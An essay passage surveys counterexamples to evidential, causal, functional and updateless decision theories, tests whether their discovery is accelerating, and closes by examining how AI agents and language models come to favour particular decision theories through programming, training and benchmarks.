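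The theorem states that for any number n, there is a problem with n options in which Emma assigns a probability of at least 1 − 1/n to Dan's decision being bad. In the proof, Dan must choose one of n opaque boxes.

1. Emma is certain that Omega, the predictor, shares her data and her initial credences. So Omega can calculate her credence that Dan will choose each box.
2. These n credences add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/n or less. Omega puts a prize in the lowest-numbered box for which this is true and leaves the others empty.
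3. Emma can do the same calculation, so she knows where the prize is, and any other choice is bad by her lights.
4. But her credence that Dan will choose the box with the prize is at most 1/n.

With three boxes and credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, the prize is in the second box, and Emma is 70% sure that Dan will miss it. With a hundred boxes, she is at least 99% sure. Telling Dan where the prize is doesn't help. If Emma expected him to listen, her credence that he would choose that box would be higher, and Omega would have put the prize somewhere else. The bound barely changes if she is very confident, rather than certain, that Omega knows her credences.

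The problem is not fair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, because the prize depends on what Emma believes about Dan, and two people who choose the same box can get different rewards. Someone who cares only about fair problems can therefore set the theorem aside. Hoang discusses AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, which escapes the theorem in a similar way by assuming that the reward for an action never depends on how likely the agent thought it was to take that action. Hoang considers this assumption unrealistic for any agent that is part of the world it acts in, since something else in that world could study the agent and exploit what it found.

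Hoang concludes that a decision procedure can choose the option with the best expected reward in some problems, but no procedure can do so in all of them. He compares this with the "no free lunch" theorems about machine learning, which suggest that no single property identifies the good learning algorithms. Advocates of Bayesian learning defend it by proving that only Bayesian methods have certain attractive properties, such as immunity to sets of bets that are sure to lose. Hoang suggests that decision theorists might do the same, but he doesn't say which property they should choose.

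### Comparing theories over a class of problems

Even if no theory wins everywhere, one may still be better than another over a limited range of problems. The abstract of *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) claims, for example, that followers of EDT and CDT would, given the option, choose to imitate a follower of TDT "on a large class of problems".

Daniel Hintze developed the idea in a 2014 thesis, *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas*. One decision procedure dominates another, in his sense, if it does well on every problem where the other does well, and on some where the other does badly. Doing well means having a higher expected utility before the problem begins. Hintze argues that TDT dominates both EDT and CDT, and that updateless decision theory dominates TDT.

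The updateless theory's dominance depends on measuring success before the problem begins. In the counterfactual mugging, the updateless agent is $4,950 ahead of the TDT agent before the coin lands, but $100 behind once it has landed tails. The result also depends on which problems are in the class. If we add Skalse's boxes, a problem built around the updateless theory, a causalist collects $2,000 and the updateless agent collects $1,000, so the updateless theory no longer dominates CDT.

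### Judging theories by their results

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, defends judging decision theories by how well their followers do. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmaceutical scientist, who tests a drug by varying the treatment and holding everything else fixed. Decision theorists can run the same sort of experiment in their heads, but they have to choose what to vary.

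| What the experiment varies | Opaque box | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The act, with the forecast held fixed | both boxes do better | both boxes do better |
| The act, with the forecast left free to vary | one box does better | both boxes do better |
| The theory the agent follows | one box does better | one box does better |

The first row corresponds to CDT and the second to EDT. Greene chooses the third because he finds it odd to think that being rational could hold people back when they are equal in ability, luck and the accuracy of their beliefs. On his account, causalists and one-boxers disagree about whether to test acts or theories, even if they agree about causation.

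This diagnoses the dispute better than most accounts do, and the method gives sensible results in other cases. In the smoking case, neither the act nor the theory affects who has the gene, so if a theory recommends abstaining, its followers lose some pleasure and gain nothing. The method also favours paying for the coin that Death can't predict, since half the people who use it survive.

Testing theories by results can also justify rules that no axiom supports. Greene cites Thomas Schelling's example of two people in separate rooms who each name "heads" or "tails" and win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either word, and people who pick at random match half the time. In practice, a large majority name heads. If 80% do, two strangers match 68% of the time. Schelling thought the best available rule is rational, whatever its justification. By this standard,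 a convention such as "the lowest number volunteers" could be part of a good decision theory.

Greene restricts which experiments count as evidence for or against a decision theory. The agent's beliefs must be accurate and her powers of calculation unlimited, and the rewards must not depend essentially on which theory she follows. He says a demon that kills causalists is no evidence against CDT, just as poisoning everyone who receives a flu treatment doesn't show that the treatment is useless. Skalse's boxes satisfy the last condition because, although they refer to a theory, they pay everyone alike. Greene suspected that no theory would do best in every suitable experiment. He therefore holds that an act is rational if it is recommended by a theory that does best in the case at hand, so the theory that determines what is rational may differ from case to case.

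Such an experiment also needs a starting point, which Greene sets at the time when the agent could first adopt a theory. If a predictor made its forecast before she was born, no theory she adopts can affect the forecast. He says that comparing the wealth of one-boxers and two-boxers then tests whatever produced these people, not their theories. His argument for one-boxing therefore doesn't cover every version of Newcomb's problem, whereas FDT recommends one box whenever the predictor modelled her decision function, however long ago.

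Sjölander's test, which imposes a theory on a whole population, has similar limits. His proof that personal decision theory is optimal assumes that people's models of their situation are correct and that the theory they follow has no direct effect on their utility. The second assumption fails in Newcomb's problem if people learn the theory before the predictor examines them, because the theory then affects the prediction as well as their choice.

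### Complete for what, and by what standard

The first section distinguished a theory that always gives a verdict from one whose verdicts are all correct. Skalse's boxes raise problems on both counts. A theory that holds the contents of the boxes fixed, like CDT, has no consistent verdict once its follower can work out what the theory permits. FDT and other theories that let the contents vary with their own recommendation do have a verdict, but their followers earn less than people who don't follow them. Whether that verdict is wrong depends on whether we compare the followers with those other people or with what the followers would have earned had their theory recommended something else.

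So a claim that a decision theory is complete has to specify a class of problems and a standard of success. Skalse's recipe supplies an exception to any claim that doesn't specify the class, and we can't tell what counts as an exception without the standard. Several defenders of these theories already limit their claims in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they don't know whether FDT is optimal, or even what optimality formally is. *coherent care*, an essay that argues for updateless decision theory against EDT and CDT, explicitly does not present it as the perfect theory.

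A relative claim of this kind can still be worthless. EDT never fails if success means choosing the option that would be the best news, and no theory beats alphabetical decision theory on problems where a predictor rewards those who follow it. Such a claim is informative only if people can state the class of problems and the standard of success without mentioning the theory, and have reasons to care about them that don't depend on already accepting it. The proof-searching result comes closest to meeting the first condition, since its definition of an extensional problem doesn't mention any decision theory. But the result doesn't cover the predictors that led people to look for new theories.

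## What the rate of discovery shows

Skalse's recipe shows that counterexamples to decision theories can never run out, but not how often people find one that others think worth discussing. Engineers judge whether a product has matured by how often faults turn up, because a falling rate suggests that few are left. Anyone who wants to judge decision theories this way first has to decide what counts as a discovery.

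### Counting the cases

The table below lists the main cases since 1969, under these rules:

1. A case is a particular decision problem. This excludes proofs and general arguments, such as Elga's, Hoang's and Taylor's, as well as Skalse's recipe.
2. Its target is EDT, CDT or a theory meant to improve on them. This excludes the Pasadena game, which threatens any theory that averages utilities.
3. Companion cases that the same person published in the same year count once.
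4. The year is the one in which the case first circulated in writing. Agent Simulates Predictor therefore gets 2010, when Drescher sent it to a private mailing list, and not 2011, when Slepnev published it.
5. A case is a variant, and doesn't count, if it keeps the structure of an earlier case and changes only the story, the numbers or the machinery.

The fifth rule requires judgment. Lewis's two prisoners face the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, so they count as a variant, even though one of the two-boxers' replies is unavailable without a predictor. Nesov's mugging over a digit of pi uses a calculation in place of a coin toss. The numbered volunteers of 2026 must act differently from one another without communicating, and loops points out that this resembles Dai's 2010 case. Spencer's Two Rooms makes the Frustrater part of a larger choice.

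In the last column, "disputed" means that people disagree about whether the theory's verdict is wrong. "Open" means that most people who work on the case agree that something goes wrong, but there is no generally accepted repair.

| Year | Case | Author | Theory hit | Kind of failure | Main reply | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Newcomb's problem | Nozick | EDT or CDT | wrong verdict | the predictor rewards irrationality | disputed |
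| 1978 | Death in Damascus | Gibbard and Harper | CDT | unstable verdict | deliberate until nothing changes | disputed |
| 1980 | Smoking lesion | Skyrms | EDT | wrong verdict | the agent can notice its own cravings | partly answered |
| 1984 | Hitchhiker | Parfit | CDT, EDT | wrong verdict | the rescue is already over | disputed |
| 1997 | Absent-minded driver | Piccione and Rubinstein | CDT, EDT | plan and choice conflict | match the credences to the theory | settled |
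| 2006 | Glass boxes | Drescher | CDT, EDT | wrong verdict | both boxes pay $1,000 more | disputed |
| 2007 | Psychopath Button | Egan | CDT | wrong verdict | deliberate for longer | disputed |
| 2009 | Counterfactual mugging | Nesov | CDT, EDT, TDT | wrong verdict | the coin has already landed | disputed |
| 2010 | Numbered copies | Dai | first UDT | wrong verdict | choose the whole policy at once | settled |
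| 2010 | Agent Simulates Predictor | Drescher | UDT | wrong verdict | choose a policy before calculating too much | open |
| 2012 | Five-and-ten | Fallenstein, Slepnev | proof-based UDT | wrong verdict | the chicken rule | partly answered |
| 2013 | Bets on the past and the laws | Ahmed | CDT | wrong verdict | deliberation changes the credences | disputed |
| 2014 | The coin Death can't predict | Ahmed | CDT | wrong verdict | the coin is no better than an unknown chance | disputed |
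| 2015 | XOR blackmail | Soares and Fallenstein | EDT | wrong verdict | choose before the letter comes | partly answered |
| 2018 | Reluctant father | Schwarz | FDT | wrong verdict | the case is unfair to FDT | disputed |
| 2019 | Bomb | MacAskill | FDT | wrong verdict | judge the policy | disputed |
| 2019 | The Frustrater | Spencer and Wells | CDT | wrong verdict | the envelope only appeals to the cautious | disputed |
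| 2019 | Troll Bridge | Demski | proof-based agents | wrong verdict | defy proofs of this kind | open |
| 2019 | Commitment races | Kokotajlo | UDT | costly conflict | renegotiate after a clash | open |
| 2021 | Boxes for a dollar | Oesterheld and Conitzer | CDT | loss of money | the loss assumes EDT's probabilities | disputed |
| 2022 | Computer best left alone | Vassend | EDT | contradiction | give up one of the two claims | partly answered |

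Choosing different dates would change little. For example, Von Korff had a version of the mugging by 2007, but moving it back two years barely affects the results below. The list also omits cases against CDT that Spencer cites, by Hunter and Richter (1978), Weirich (2004), and Hare and Hedden (2016).

### Is discovery speeding up?

Suppose that n cases turn up over T years at a constant rate. Each is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the period, so their average date should be near the middle, T/2. Chance will move the average, typically by about T/√(12n). Laplace's trend test compares the actual average with the middle, using this as the unit:

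U = (mean event time − T/2) / (T/√(12n))

Tsang (2012), in *A Review on Trend Tests for Failure Data Analysis*, explains that if the rate is constant, U follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Values outside ±1.96 then occur 5% of the time. A value above about 2 is evidence that events are coming faster, and a value below about −2 is evidence that they are slowing down. If the events are a machine's breakdowns, a value below −2 suggests that the machine is becoming more reliable.

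The count starts with Newcomb's problem in 1969, so T is 57 years. The 20 later cases appeared an average of 39.6 years after it, around the middle of 2008. At a constant rate, the expected average would be 28.5 years, with a standard error of 3.68. So U = (39.6 − 28.5)/3.68, or about 3.0, which is strong evidence of acceleration if the 20 cases are separate discoveries. Adding Spencer's three extra cases lowers U to 2.9.

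Counting differently can remove the trend:

| What counts as an event | Events | U |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 cases, plus Lewis's prisoners, Two Rooms, Skalse's boxes and the volunteers | 24 | 3.5 |
| The 20 cases | 20 | 3.0 |
| Only cases against EDT or CDT | 13 | 1.6 |
| The first case with each mechanism | 9 | 0.6 |
| The first case in each new family | 4 | 0.0 |
| The 20 cases, with the clock starting in 2006 | 15 | −0.6 |

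The nine mechanisms are:

- choices that undermine themselves (1978)
- harmless acts that bring bad news (1980)
- giving something up for an outcome that is already settled (1984)
- one rule that has to act in several places (1997)
- agents that out-think their predictors (2010)
- proofs that make themselves true (2012)
- bets on the past and the laws of nature (2013)
- safe options that CDT never prefers (2014)
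- races to commit (2019)

The coin, the Frustrater and the boxes for a dollar count as one discovery here, because all three rely on CDT always valuing at least one of two risky options as highly as the safe one.

The four broader families begin with self-undermining choice in 1978, followed by conflict between policy and action in 1984, logical uncertainty in 2010 and commitment races in 2019. The remaining cases, such as the smoking lesion and XOR blackmail, belong with Newcomb's problem. The four starting dates average 28.75 years after 1969, almost exactly the middle of the period. This is weak evidence of a constant rate. With only four events, U can't exceed 1.96 unless their average date is later than 2013, so the test could easily miss a real acceleration.

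The last row is more informative, with five cases in the 37 years up to 2006 and 15 in the 20 years since. The rate rose more than fivefold but hasn't kept rising, so the record looks like a single jump at about the time people outside philosophy departments began working on these problems. Because 2006 was chosen after looking at the dates, this comparison is a description, not a proper test.

### A comparison with software flaws

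Software security researchers have had the same trouble with counting. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people find flaws in a given piece of software at a constant rate for long periods. Finding and repairing flaws is supposed to make software safer, but a constant rate would suggest that nearly as many remain as before.

Ozment (2005), in *Software Security Growth Modeling*, examined security flaws found over 54 months in OpenBSD 2.2, an operating system whose developers take particular care over security. Someone who finds one flaw in badly written code often finds several more nearby. Ozment counted 79 flaws when he treated these separately and 68 when he grouped related ones. The rate of discovery declined more clearly in the separate count, but for long stretches of the period he couldn't rule out a constant rate with either count. Of the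 seven statistical models of reliability growth he tried, three fitted the grouped count and none fitted the separate count, probably because the models assume that one discovery doesn't lead to the next.

Discoveries in decision theory lead to one another. Ahmed's coin builds on Death in Damascus, and Troll Bridge exploits a rule that others had added to deal with the five-and-ten problem. The grouped counts are therefore the fairer use of Laplace's test, and they show no clear trend. But grouping can lead to the opposite mistake, because it hides how much damage a few old ideas do if a field keeps finding new ways to use them.

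*Milk or Wine*, by Ozment and Schechter, did find a significant decline over seven and a half years of data. People reported 58 flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. Both figures include only flaws already in the code when the period began, so newly written code couldn't add to them. The closest equivalent for decision theory is to count only cases against EDT and CDT, the two oldest theories. That lowers U to 1.6, which is too low to show that discovery is speeding up but gives no sign of a decline.

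### Estimating how many cases are missing

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, letting them go and then making a second catch. If the first catch has n₁ fish, the second has n₂ and m fish are in both, the estimate is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

because the marked share of the second catch, m/n₂, should be close to the marked share of the whole lake, n₁/N. This method is called capture-recapture. Medical researchers use it to check literature searches. Airey, Spoor and colleagues, in *Using the capture-recapture technique in systematic literature searches*, compared a search of the MEDLINE database with a search by hand to estimate how many clinical trials both had missed. For one journal, *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature* estimates that the two methods together missed two articles, with a range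 of 0 to 6.

For decision theory, philosophy journals and online forums could serve as the two catches, and two existing lists allow a rough estimate. A footnote in Spencer cites seven works by academic philosophers that contain alleged counterexamples to CDT. Timelines Wiki, which concentrates on theories discussed on forums, lists five problem cases after Newcomb's problem: the smoking lesion, the absent-minded driver, Egan's cases, the counterfactual mugging and Agent Simulates Predictor. Only Egan's paper is on both lists, so the estimate of N is 7 × 5 / 1 = 35. If the lists shared one more item, the estimate would drop to 17.5, which is fewer than the number of cases in the table.

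The overlap is so small that the estimate is nearly worthless, and the lists also aren't independent. Spencer was collecting cases against CDT, whereas the wiki's author was interested mainly in updateless theories and their relatives. When two people search in different places, their lists overlap less than they would by chance, which makes the estimate too high.

A thorough search of journals and forums would probably make the estimate too low instead, because each group reads the other's work. Yudkowsky took the hitchhiker from Parfit's book, and XOR blackmail went from a technical report to the *Journal of Philosophy*. Suppose there are 40 cases and each group would find 15 of them by itself. The expected overlap is then between five and six, and the formula gives about 40. But if borrowing raises the overlap to 10, the formula gives 22.5. Memorable cases also raise the overlap, because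 both groups are likely to pick them up. For both reasons, the estimate from such a search is best read as a minimum.

The estimate also assumes that the set of counterexamples stays fixed. But nobody could have published a counterexample to FDT before the theory existed, and Skalse's recipe sets no limit on the number of possible problems. At best, N estimates how many cases people with these interests would by now have thought worth writing up, which depends on those people as much as on the theories.

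### More people looking

Ozment warns that a trend test is reliable only if search effort stays constant. Ideally, one would measure time in hours of work, adjusted for skill, instead of calendar years. He had no such figures for software, and suggested counting the people who post to security mailing lists as a substitute.

Timelines Wiki provides a crude measure of the amount of work in decision theory by counting Google Scholar results for certain phrases each year. "Normative decision theory" rose from 5,060 results in 1980 to 91,800 in 2012, then fell to 43,800 in 2020. Laplace's test can use accumulated mentions in place of years. For the sixteen cases in the table that date from 1981 to 2020, U is 3.7 in calendar time and 1.6 in mentions of "normative decision theory", with missing years interpolated. Using mentions of the broader phrase "decision theory", U is 2.1.

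The figures may fall after 2012 only because Google had not finished indexing recent work when the wiki's author collected them in 2021. If the 2012 level continued, the 1.6 becomes 1.2. Very few people who use these phrases are looking for counterexamples, so the exact values mean little. But the adjustment removes more than half the excess in most versions, which suggests that much of the acceleration came from the field's growth.

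Counting mentions of decision theory also doesn't show how unevenly effort grew. LessWrong opened in 2009, and MIRI paid people to work on the problems that produced several of the later entries. A small group that studies predictors full-time may find more cases than a thousand economists who mention decision theory in passing.

### Which cases people remember, and why they made them

The table lists cases that people still discuss. When Kment names troublesome cases for CDT beyond the ones he tries to solve, he mentions nothing earlier than Egan's 2007 paper. He wasn't writing a history, but habits like this cause people to forget minor older cases while they still discuss equally minor recent ones, so the table exaggerates the acceleration. But it undercounts the newest cases, because people need a few years to decide whether a case matters. The lack of entries after 2022 therefore doesn't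 show that discovery has stopped.

People also build cases to support a theory. The abstract of *Cheating Death in Damascus* presents new counterexamples to EDT and CDT together with a theory that "simultaneously solves" them and the older ones. In April 2017, MIRI cited XOR blackmail as a problem in which FDT outperforms EDT, and one of the paper's two authors had helped invent it. This is a normal way to argue, but it means a new theory tends to come with counterexamples to its rivals. Those counterexamples show where the theories differ, and their inventors had good reason to look for differences that favour the new theory.

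Critics also design cases to target particular theories. In Schwarz's story of the reluctant father, the agent's father followed FDT. Heighn, a defender of FDT quoted in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, objects that this detail directly punishes followers of FDT, who cannot do better than to have children. This is a fair objection to comparing them with causalists, whose fathers face no such condition. But the father's choice can depend on the son's decision function only if the father follows FDT or something close to it, and a case that tests what is distinctive about a theory will nearly always look tailored to it.

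### What past failures predict

In 1981 the philosopher of science Larry Laudan listed theories that had explained a great deal and that scientists later rejected, such as the theory that heat is a fluid and the theory that light travels through an ether. Philosophers call the argument they draw from such lists the pessimistic induction: since so many successful theories of the past turned out to be false, our present ones probably are too. The corresponding argument about decision theory would be:

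1. Each leading decision theory so far has met cases in which many competent people reject its verdict.
2. The current theories don't differ from the earlier ones in any way that would protect them.
3. So the current theories, and probably their successors, will meet such cases too.

The best evidence for this is how quickly each theory ran into trouble, rather than the trend. Jeffrey published his theory in 1965, and Newcomb's problem appeared four years later. Gibbard and Harper set out a version of CDT and described Death in Damascus in the same paper. Dai found the mistake in his first updateless theory after six months. Yudkowsky and Soares released their paper on FDT in October 2017, and Schwarz criticized it in 2018. Given this record, we shouldn't expect a new theory to go unchallenged for long, whatever the value of U.

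But challenging a theory does not necessarily refute it. Laudan's list was persuasive because scientists had accepted those theories and then abandoned them. Decision theorists have abandoned neither EDT nor CDT, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* notes that neither had persuaded enough critics to become the consensus choice. FDT has never been generally accepted. Bentham's Bulldog jokes that it has almost no academic supporters, and Armstrong counts himself as one more. The induction is therefore much better evidence that further disputed cases will appear than that every present theory is false.

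### Refutation as a way of improving theories

Imre Lakatos gave a more hopeful account of counterexamples. In his book *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), an imaginary class discusses Euler's formula for solids with flat faces: the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, which gives 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4.

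Some of the pupils say the hollow cube isn't a proper solid, a move Lakatos calls monster-barring. Others restrict the formula to solids without such defects. Lakatos's favorite approach was to go back to the proof, find the step the hollow cube violates, and make that step an explicit condition. The theorem then covers fewer solids, but people understand why it holds.

Each of these responses has a counterpart in decision theory. Calling a problem unfair is often monster-barring, until someone defines "fair" without thinking of the case they want to exclude. Hintze's comparison of theories over a class of problems is a restriction. Dai responded to the numbered copies in the way Lakatos preferred, by finding the false assumption in his procedure and correcting it. Sixteen years later, the same correction handled the thousand volunteers, provided they all break ties in the same way. Success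 on a problem that nobody had in mind when making a repair is much better evidence for the repair than success on the problem that prompted it.

Other repairs have done less well, such as the chicken rule, which works against the agent in Troll Bridge. Of the 20 later cases in the table, only two are settled. Four are partly answered, three are open, and 11 are disputed.

The two settled cases may have been settled because everyone agrees on the right outcome. The driver should keep to the best plan, and the copies should each get $10, so the only question was which procedure would achieve this. In the disputed cases, people disagree about what the agent should do. Lakatos's pupils can all count the corners, edges and faces of a hollow cube, so they never argue about whether corners minus edges plus faces equals 4. Spencer describes the debate over CDT as an impasse because one side doubts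 the intuitions the other relies on. Refinement works well for the parts of decision theory that resemble engineering or mathematics, and much less well for the dispute Nozick started.

### The rate as a measure of effort

The count may mostly reflect how many people were searching for counterexamples and what they were paid or inclined to search for. This fits the jump after 2006, the drop in U after adjusting for mentions, and the fact that counterexamples to UDT and FDT appeared where people were already working on those theories.

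If this is right, a quiet period would be weak evidence that a theory is sound. Timelines Wiki summarizes 2006 to 2010 as "Drescher, TDT, UDT" and puts "stagnation?" beside 2012, but ten of the 20 cases came after 2012. An observer who took the lull to mean that the main problems were known would not have anticipated Bomb, the Frustrater, Troll Bridge or commitment races.

However, effort can't be the whole explanation, because no amount of searching would have produced the Frustrater case if CDT sometimes recommended the envelope. Although the individual cases are evidence about the theories, how quickly people found them is mainly evidence about the field. This reading fits the numbers best of the three, though it is compatible with Lakatos's account of what people do with a case once they have it.

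### The Gettier cases

Something similar happened with the concept of knowledge. Many philosophers had assumed that knowledge is justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples in a paper about three pages long. In one, Smith has excellent evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but most philosophers agree that it isn't knowledge.

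A long series of repairs followed, and critics answered them with new counterexamples. One early proposal was that knowledge must not rest on a false belief. Critics replied with the case of a driver who looks at a real barn in a district full of convincing fakes. The driver relies on no obvious falsehood, yet many people deny that he knows it is a barn. In 1981 Nozick published a theory that requires, among other things, that the person would not have held the belief if it had been false. Saul Kripke pointed out that, under this theory, if none of the fakes is red, someone looking at a real red barn could know that it is a red barn without knowing that it is a barn.

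In 1994 Linda Zagzebski gave a general recipe for counterexamples to theories of knowledge, which plays much the same role as Skalse's. It applies to any theory on which a false belief can meet all the conditions for knowledge other than truth. One describes such a belief, then adds a stroke of luck that makes it true. The result satisfies the theory but doesn't look like knowledge. The recipe explains why the counterexamples kept coming, and it makes their number uninteresting. To escape it, a theory would have to rule out justified false beliefs of this kind. The only comparable escape from Skalse's recipe is to deny that his boxes make a fair comparison.

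Counterexamples count more firmly against theories of knowledge than against decision theories. Nearly everyone who hears about Smith's coins gives the same answer, so defenders of the old definition of knowledge could hardly accept what it implied about the case. Philosophers are still split over Newcomb's problem, and a theorist on either side can call the other side's intuition a mistake. A count of Gettier cases is therefore closer to a count of refutations than the table above is.

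Many epistemologists eventually moved on to other questions without agreeing on a definition of knowledge. Timothy Williamson, for example, argued in 2000 that knowledge is basic and that philosophers should use it to explain belief and justification, instead of the reverse. Such a change of interest would naturally have led to fewer new counterexamples to the old definitions, even if no one had repaired those definitions.

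## How far AI agents depend on these theories

Epistemologists could leave the definition of knowledge unsettled because people don't need one to know things. AI agents may likewise be able to choose well without a settled decision theory. This depends partly on how an agent would come to use a theory. Its developers could program it to calculate a theory's formula and act on the result. Its training could reward certain choices until it behaved as if it followed a theory. Or it could know the theories from reading about them, and reason with one when asked.

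Most current AI agents run on language models. Developers train these models to predict text and then adjust them by reinforcement learning, which makes choices that earned a high reward more likely. Nobody programs them with a decision theory, but they can reason with the theories when asked, often very well. It is less clear whether training has given them a stable way of making decisions, because what a model says about Newcomb's problem may not match what it does in a game.

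### Agents programmed with a rule

Agents that calculate a decision rule exist mainly as small research programs. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents some that use infra-Bayesianism, a framework Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator introduced in 2020. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives every hypothesis a probability and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave some hypotheses without probabilities. It scores each policy by the expected reward it would earn under the worst of those hypotheses, and chooses the highest-scoring policy. Suppose one slot machine pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent always plays the second, because its worst-case probability is 0.4 and the first machine's is 0.3.

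In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. The agent chooses a probability p of taking only the opaque box. A predictor with accuracy α reads this policy and forecasts one-boxing with probability

p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

The agent's average reward in dollars is ten times the probability that the opaque box is full, plus 1 − p, the probability that it also takes the dollar. Switching from always taking both boxes (p = 0) to always taking one (p = 1) therefore changes the average reward by 10(2α − 1) − 1, which is positive when the predictor's accuracy α is above 0.55. The agent took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, one-boxing averages $9 and two-boxing $2.

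The agent in this test takes one box because its program scores whole policies and lets the predictor's forecast vary with them. Learning played no part, since the program already contained the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and neither did caution about the worst case, since the problem was fully specified. A causalist will therefore see the result as a consequence of the program, not as an argument for one-boxing.

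The framework also partly resembles updateless decision theory. When an observation rules out a possibility, the agent still counts the reward its policy would have earned there toward the policy's score. This is meant to keep the agent's later choices consistent with its original plan.

Planning for the worst can reduce an agent's reward when the worst is unlikely. In another experiment, the better of two slot machines carried a small risk of losing 1,000 in some worlds. When 99% of worlds contained this trap, Bayesian agents that had put the risk at 1% had a catastrophe rate of about 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. But when only 1% of worlds contained it, the infra-Bayesian agent typically fell about 40 points short of the best policy, while a well-informed Bayesian agent that took the best-looking option fell 0.4 points short. All these problems are tiny, and Aryal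 and colleagues leave larger ones to future work.

### Agents that have to predict themselves

AIXI, Hutter's ideal learning agent, is separate from its world and affects it only through its actions, like a person pressing buttons to play a video game. A real agent is part of the world it has to predict. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies the most direct way to put AIXI into its world, called joint AIXI, in which the agent predicts its own actions along with its observations. Joint AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about the combined sequence and gives simpler ones more weight. When it takes an action, the hypotheses that predicted that action gain weight, so its reasoning is much like EDT's.

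Joint AIXI can fail to learn a very simple world in which action 1 earns a reward of 1 and action 0 earns a reward of 0. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability it assigns to the correct rewards shrinks towards zero. An adversary has to choose these actions, and no computer program could generate them. Joint AIXI might never act this way by itself, so the proof doesn't show that it would fail in practice. It can learn any deterministic world if its predictions are rescaled so that the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that rescaling also works when chance is involved, but the question is open.

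They prefer an approach that uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can also consult it. With it, an agent can form accurate hypotheses about agents like itself, so it no longer has to treat its own actions as if an adversary had picked them. But the agent still needs unlimited computing power.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses reflective oracles to let several agents predict one another. It assumes that each agent initially gives some positive probability to the true description of the whole universe, including the agent itself. The agents' predictions then become accurate, and their behaviour approaches an equilibrium in which each does what is best by its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with other agents' choices.

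Such correlations follow from the preference for simple hypotheses. It takes less information to describe a universe in which two agents run the same program than one in which they run two unrelated programs. An agent that favours short descriptions will therefore expect others to choose somewhat as it does, and may cooperate with a copy of itself for that reason. This is a good argument for expecting similar agents to act alike, but a causalist can accept the correlation and still deny that it is a reason to cooperate.

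Like these agents, language models can predict their own actions as well as their surroundings. But developers who turn a language model into an agent usually treat its predictions only as a starting point, then change its behaviour directly with reinforcement learning.

### What training rewards

Reinforcement learning can push an agent towards the choices that CDT recommends even if nobody intends this. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 result by James Bell and others about agents that learn how much reward to expect from each action. When the payoffs depend on the agent's policy, such agents can settle only on a ratifiable policy, so they cannot settle on taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

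Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 mentions a similar argument, that many training methods select actions that cause high reward. Suppose a developer gives a model the twin prisoner's dilemma and samples 16 answers. Two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1. The developer scores each answer by its average result against the other 15 and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If eight answers cooperate and eight defect, each cooperating answer scores −1/15 and each defecting answer scores 16/15. Training therefore makes defection more likely, although 16 cooperators would score 1 each and 16 defectors would score 0.

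Researchers who trained the Chinese language model Kimi K2.6 in this way, on 32 versions of the problem, found that its opinions changed along with its behaviour. It became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On 130 questions about what an agent should do, 24 of its answers moved from EDT's recommendation to CDT's, and two moved the other way. The researchers designed the training to produce this effect with few resources, and commercial developers are unlikely to use anything so direct. The direction of the change also depends on the scoring, since scoring each answer by the total both players earned would reinforce cooperation instead. A model's apparent decision theory may therefore depend more on how someone scored its practice games than on any argument about rationality.

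### What models answer when asked

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and others published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems to find out what language models understood and which theory they favoured. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the current version, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. The 407 questions that test understanding have correct answers, which a second expert checked. Guessing gets 40% of them right. The other 130 are about matters on which the theories disagree, such as whether to take one box.

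According to Anthropic, the 2024 study found that models that understood the theories better were also more likely to side with EDT. Anthropic found the same pattern in its own recent models. Both understanding and agreement with EDT increased when a model did more computing before it answered. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, Claude Fable 5 was answering 98% of the understanding questions correctly. A score that high leaves little room for the questions to distinguish between the best models.

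"Agreement with EDT" may be a misleading description, because the questions don't distinguish EDT from FDT. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which Claude Mythos 5 had worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90, Mythos concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose their recommendation over CDT's. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT and not EDT, and it followed FDT ten times. By Mythos's own account of the theories, its choices therefore matched FDT in 100 cases, EDT in at most 92 and CDT in ten. No expert had checked what FDT recommends in these problems, so some of Mythos's conclusions about it may be wrong.

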